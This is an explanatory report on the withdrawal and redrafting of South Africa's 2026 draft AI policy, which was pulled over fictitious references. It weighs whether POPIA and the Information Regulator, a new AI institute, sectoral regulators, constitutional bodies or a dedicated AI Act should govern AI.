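Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal became public on 5 June. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, said the withdrawal would allow the policy to be reworked so that it achieved its goals and set national standards for ethical AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). A notice in the Government Gazette on 12 June formally withdrew the draft "in its entirety" from that date, as quoted in ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Comments had been due by 10 June, so the draft formally remained open for the whole consultation period, even though the minister responsible for it had abandoned it in April.

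The withdrawal did not change the Regulator's powers, which come from POPIA and PAIA. It also did not settle the argument over institutions. Malatsi told MPs in May that much of the draft's substance had not been widely contested before the false references were discovered. But the passages proposing the seven bodies cite no research, real or invented, so replacing the false references would not show that South Africa needs an AI Regulatory Authority, or that the Regulator could not do some of that authority's work.

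### Who is writing the new version?

A team inside the DCDT is writing the redraft, with advice from a panel of seven experts. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel. Mzekandaba lists the other members as two academics, two lawyers, a member of the National Planning Commission and a cybersecurity specialist from the CSIR, which would have sat beside the Information Regulator in the proposed forum. No panel member comes from the Regulator.

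The panel can recommend that the DCDT revise, expand or remove any policy position, so it could advise against some or all of the seven bodies. It also suggests verified sources, answers questions from the minister and gives a final opinion on whether the new text reflects its recommendations. It cannot compel the department to follow its advice.

The arrangements the DCDT described to Parliament in May gave the Regulator no specific role. Officials may be consulting it privately, as they did before the first draft, and the Regulator can comment when the redraft becomes public. POPIA also lets it examine a proposed government policy and report to the justice minister. Doing so would be most useful before Cabinet approves the redraft, but the Regulator would need to see the text before then.

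The timetable has slipped since May, when the DCDT planned to submit the new version to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September, Malatsi was promising a new draft by March, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). In late October, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the redraft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. The department will not release the text until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026).

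Officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee in November that they had no mandate to brief MPs, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the team had met its 30 November deadline. Malatsi had told MPs in May that he wanted to finish the policy by 31 March 2027, the end of the financial year. On the current timetable, Cabinet will only be considering whether to release a draft for comment by then. If it approves the draft at the end of March and the DCDT again allows 60 days, consultation will run until about the end of May. Officials must then revise the text and return to Cabinet before South Africa has a final AI policy.

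## Should data protection law, a new regulator or several regulators govern AI?

None of the main proposals would exempt AI from POPIA. People disagree about who should deal with the harms that POPIA doesn't cover, and whether that requires a new institution, a new statute or better use of existing institutions and statutes.

### Submissions on the 2024 framework and the 2026 draft

In a published summary of its submission on the 2024 framework, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, welcomed the framework's commitment to privacy. It also asked for clear enforcement mechanisms and a connection between AI governance and existing data policies, both of which were gaps in the framework. The summary does not recommend a particular regulator. Mozilla complained that the framework "was not made readily accessible to the public" and called for young people in particular to have a say.

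Access to the public comments improved somewhat in 2026. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies said in its Gazette notice that it would treat everyone who commented on the draft as having agreed to the disclosure of their submission on request, unless they objected on a ground in PAIA. Publishing all the comments online would have been simpler, but a researcher could ask for them and, if the department refused, complain to the Regulator, which enforces PAIA.

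ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology developers, sent its comments on the 2026 draft on 10 June, after Malatsi announced the withdrawal but before it became formal. ACT asked the DCDT to work out how existing law applies to AI before creating new authorities. If South Africa needed more coordination, ACT preferred "a single, clearly mandated coordinating function" to several separate bodies, because a small developer would otherwise have to interpret and answer to each one. ACT has an interest in the matter because its members would bear some of that burden, but a borrower with seven places to take her complaint would face much the same problem.

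ACT also firmly opposed the AI Insurance Superfund. It assumed that developers and deployers would pay for the fund through levies, which large firms would hardly notice but start-ups might owe before they had earned anything. It also argued that pooled compensation weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because a firm that could have built a safer system no longer pays the full cost of the harm. Levies that rose with the claims against a firm, as insurance premiums do, would restore some of that incentive. It is also unclear whether firms would have paid for the fund, since DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) presumed that taxpayers would.

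### The Regulator's own position

In April 2023, soon after Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, Tlakula said the Regulator needed to understand such technologies before regulating them, according to NGO Pulse's *InfoReg examines regulation of ChatGPT, AI in SA* (2023). She gave no timetable because direct marketing and surveillance technologies were more urgent. She also wondered whether regulation could deal with the risks at all.

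Two years later, Alison Tilley, a member of the Regulator, said its view of AI "has shifted a little". Malinga (2025) reported in *Information Regulator readies for AI era* that Tilley expected the Regulator to be drawn into making sure that AI treats people with dignity. She described POPIA as requiring a human in the loop when companies automate decisions, but section 71 does not go that far. Tilley also warned that the Regulator "can't pivot quickly to new things", which matters for any plan to give it more work.

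The Regulator was more assertive by November 2025, after the G20 summit in Johannesburg. The Information Regulator (2025) said that data protection and transparency "should be the bedrock of AI development, deployment and use", and offered to help the government write its AI strategy. Tlakula had also told a G20 task force that data protection and access to information laws should help eliminate "information disorders", a term that usually covers misinformation and disinformation. The Regulator itself may therefore have influenced the 2026 draft's odd plan to strengthen its work against misinformation.

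Tlakula set out her fullest position at a webinar in May 2026, where she argued that POPIA should remain the legal backbone of AI regulation and that AI-specific rules should complement it, according to Juta's *POPIA and AI* (2026). She called POPIA and AI "frenemies", because AI systems often rely on the large-scale collection and profiling that POPIA restricts. She also criticised new laws and policies that mention POPIA in general terms without building privacy into their provisions. Her criticism fits the 2026 draft, which invoked POPIA repeatedly but treated "local personal data" as a public good.

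The backbone argument is about which law should come first, not which institution should enforce the rest. Tlakula could get what she wanted even if a separate body enforced the AI-specific rules, as long as those rules did not weaken POPIA. In Juta's account, she does not ask for the Regulator to become the AI regulator.

By September she was frustrated. South Africa has no national AI policy, "so it's a free for all", she told Mzekandaba, and organisations write their own policies if they have any. "Free for all" is an exaggeration, because POPIA already binds these organisations. But a national policy could at least get the Regulator involved earlier. Mukelani Dimba, the Regulator's executive for education and communication, said developers invite it into sandboxes only when they want to scale up, and "it's too late by that time".

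### Where POPIA falls short

The main advantage of governing AI through data protection law is that most of the framework already exists. POPIA applies in every sector, and the Regulator can use its powers without waiting for a new law. Many of AI's privacy problems are also familiar. Juta cites the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that AI often "remixes" existing risks in more complex and powerful ways.

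In *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws*, Davis and Trott (2024) concluded that data protection law offers some protection but not enough. They focused on inferred information, de-identification and automated decisions.

AI systems can infer things that people have never disclosed, such as a customer's gender from her shopping history at a retailer. Davis and Trott argue that POPIA does not make clear whether such inferences are personal information. The gap may be smaller than they suggest, because POPIA defines personal information as information relating to an identifiable person and does not require that the person supplied it. Their practical objection, that the customer can't correct an inference she doesn't know about, is harder to answer. Inferences are also only probable, so the model will be wrong about some customers.

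An organisation may try to de-identify its records by removing names and believe that nobody can restore them, while another company has the software and additional data to do so. Davis and Trott point out that POPIA's test of a "reasonably foreseeable method" has no clear threshold. Very little information about people falls outside the Act if the existence of powerful AI is enough to make re-identification foreseeable. But if only the organisation's own abilities count, its records could become identifiable as soon as it shares them. The Supreme Court of Appeal may clarify part of this if it hears the matric results case.

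The most serious gap is that POPIA does not oblige a company to tell people when software alone made a decision about them. The woman whose bank refused her a home loan may have a right to make representations under section 71, but she might never use that right because she assumes an employee read her file. Asking the bank may not help. Davis and Trott cite research by ALT Advisory, where Trott worked, which found that some of the largest companies could not give meaningful answers when people asked whether and how automated systems used their information.

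Werksmans add that the 2026 draft did not explain how section 71 relates to people's rights to object to processing and to correct their information. Those rights could help a loan applicant whose rejection falls outside section 71 because an employee signed it.

But these are largely weaknesses of POPIA, not of data protection law in general. Davis and Trott found that 30 of Africa's 38 data protection laws, some of them still drafts in March 2023, had a provision on automated decisions. Benin's law arguably goes furthest. It requires organisations to tell people about an automated decision and explain its logic and likely consequences. They must also get the data protection authority's approval before using automated processing that is likely to exclude people from a right, service or contract.

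South Africa's Parliament could add similar duties to POPIA without creating an AI regulator. The Regulator could introduce part of the approval requirement without Parliament, by using its power to demand prior authorisation for processing that carries a particular risk. A duty to notify people might not be very controversial, since even ACT, which generally wants fewer obligations for developers, supports plain-language notice of automated decisions and a way to contest them.

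### A harm without personal information

Amending POPIA would not help when AI causes harm without using anyone's personal information. The 2026 draft, with its fictitious sources, is itself an example, and Tlakula used it in her webinar to illustrate the risks of AI. But POPIA's information quality condition covers only personal information, so the Regulator could not have fined the DCDT for citing a journal that does not exist. (If a false reference had named a real academic, she might have had a complaint about that entry.)

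An AI regulator might not have done better than the journalists who found the false references. A rule that officials must declare their use of AI and check every source might have prevented them, and the government could adopt such a rule without creating a new regulator.

Other harms make a stronger case for looking beyond POPIA. ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026) describes the doctoral thesis of Nokuthula Olorunju, a University of Cape Town legal scholar who counts copyright infringement and environmental damage among the risks of AI. If a developer copied a novelist's books, the novelist would need copyright law, and a town would need environmental law if a data centre strained its water supply. Whether South Africa also needs an AI regulator depends partly on whether the bodies that enforce those laws can get the technical evidence they need.

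### An independent AI body

Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a professor of cyber law and one of the Regulator's first members, thinks it should not also regulate AI. At a conference in November, he said he wants an independent AI institute that works with the Regulator on data issues (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*). "I don't think creating an institute now would hurt," he said. He thinks the president should create it by proclamation and let it start setting up, with legislation to follow.

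A specialist body could examine AI systems whether or not they used personal information. It could also hire engineers to test models, while the Regulator kept working through thousands of complaints and breach notifications. Tilley's remark about how slowly the Regulator can change course supports this point.

He is also right that institutions take time to build. The Regulator existed for about four and a half years before it could enforce POPIA. If an AI institute created today took as long, it would start enforcing in mid-2031.

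However, the Regulator's early years also show the weakness of his plan. The Regulator had members and an office but not yet its main powers. An institute created by proclamation would probably be in the same position. It could hire staff, study AI systems and advise the government, but it would need an Act of Parliament before it could search a company's premises or fine the company.

A proclamation might also leave the institute too close to the government it would have to oversee. Snail ka Mtuze himself praised the Regulator for taking action against the justice department, which he said pays its costs. Its members could do this with some confidence because POPIA protects their independence. The head of an institute that the president had created, and could perhaps abolish, would have less reason to risk confronting the government.

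Coordination would also take more of the institute's time than his proposal implies. Credit scoring, automated recruitment and facial recognition all use personal information, so the institute and the Regulator would both have an interest in many of the cases that matter most to individuals. They would need a rule about which acts first and whether one must accept the other's findings, because otherwise a bank could tell each body that the other was already dealing with the matter.

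### Existing regulators, each in its own sector

The main reason for leaving AI to existing regulators is that each sector needs different expertise. People who know how to investigate a diagnostic tool that injures patients are unlikely to be much good at investigating a credit model that wrongly keeps families from buying a house. This was part of the DCDT's thinking in February 2026. Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) reports that the department planned an overarching policy, with a strategy for each sector to follow under that sector's existing rules. The firm compared this with the approach in the United Kingdom and India, and contrasted it with the European Union's comprehensive AI Act.

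The department may be returning to this idea. In July, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* that the government would provide guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. This plan may still change, since the DCDT changed course soon after its February briefing.

DLA Piper wanted the government to use existing law and its experience with POPIA where possible, but warned that flexible regulation could produce inconsistent standards across sectors. Some uses of AI don't belong to any one sector. Suppose a bank, a private hospital and a mine buy the same software to rank job applicants. Financial regulators supervise how the bank treats customers but not how it hires, and the hospital's and the mine's regulators have similar limits. Labour law prohibits unfair discrimination by all three, but an applicant would struggle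 to prove it without access to the software. The Information Regulator could assess all three employers because the software profiles people.

General-purpose models are another difficulty. ACT argued that responsibility for a risk should rest with whoever can reduce it, and that a small company often can't inspect or change the model it builds on. This is a good argument against punishing the small company. But if the developer is responsible instead, the sectoral approach has a gap, because a health regulator may supervise the clinic that uses a chatbot but have no authority over the foreign developer that trained the underlying model. ACT's single coordinating function could help regulators share what they learn about the developer, but would not give any of them power over it.

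### Constitutional and human rights institutions

Olorunju wants a binding approach grounded in the Constitution, because she sees AI as a threat to equality and dignity as well as privacy. In her thesis, she warns that AI systems can reproduce racial and gender bias when their training data reflects past discrimination. A credit model could use accurate, lawfully collected information and still refuse Black applicants more often, since apartheid left their families with less property to borrow against. The Regulator could find little wrong with the information itself, so the Human Rights Commission would be better placed to assess whether the outcome was fair.

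The Commission is one of the "chapter nine institutions", which the Constitution establishes to support democracy. Others include the Commission for Gender Equality and the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government. Olorunju told ITWeb that all of the constitutional institutions could have a role in regulating AI.

Olorunju (2026), in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation*, wrote that the country has enough laws but "lacks uniformity and coherence", and she blamed overlapping jurisdictions and conflicting mandates. Involving every institution could make this worse. To address this, she proposes clarifying the mandates first, avoiding duplicate structures and creating one interdisciplinary body to oversee AI. Her proposal is therefore closer to Snail ka Mtuze's than the emphasis on existing institutions suggests.

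The chapter nine institutions would also need technical staff and, in some cases, stronger powers. The Human Rights Commission can investigate, report and take steps to secure redress, but it can't fine a company as the Regulator can. The Public Protector can order binding remedies but investigates the state, so it couldn't investigate a private bank's scoring model. These institutions seem best suited to investigating discrimination and misuse of AI by government, with another body handling routine audits.

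Olorunju is more persuasive on the need for binding rules. She argues that organisations left to regulate themselves tend to choose the principles that most easily fit what they already do. A lender might promise transparency about its chatbot but not about its credit model.

### A dedicated AI Act

Malatsi had already been asked about legislation when Parliament's communications committee considered the proposal for a dedicated AI Act in November. In a written reply to Parliament, he said he could not give a date for introducing "a comprehensive AI Safety and Equity Bill" because the government first had to consult on its policy, according to Legalbrief's *SA drafts policy to regulate AI use* (2026). It is unclear whether the proposed Act is connected with that bill.

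An Act would give AI policy legal force, but Parliament would still have to decide whether the Regulator, a new authority, existing regulators or some combination of them should govern AI. The 2026 draft borrowed the EU's language of risk categories but, as Werksmans complained, left the definitions for later. The EU's law attaches assessments, monitoring and penalties to its categories, and a South African Act could do the same. It could also prevent the "turf disputes" that Werksmans foresaw among the seven proposed bodies by specifying which one leads and whose decision prevails.

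Opponents of legislation usually argue that it would hold back the industry. ACT cautioned against copying the EU's law because fixed compliance steps cost small firms proportionately more and often apply to harmless uses. The technology investor Stafford Masie warned that the 2026 draft risked "regulating away" South Africa's participation in the global AI economy, TechCentral reported. Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs the communications committee, argues instead that governance is a strategic advantage (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). Both sides could be right about different rules. A duty to tell a borrower that software refused her loan would cost a lender very little, but compulsory certification of every model could ruin a start-up.

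Delay is the more serious objection. POPIA became enforceable about eight years after Parliament passed it, and an AI Act on that timetable would regulate systems that its drafters had never seen. Parliament could reduce the risk by putting general duties in the Act and leaving technical details to regulations, which are easier to update. It could also start with a short amendment to POPIA that requires notice of automated decisions. The Regulator could enforce that without waiting for a decision on who should regulate the rest of AI.
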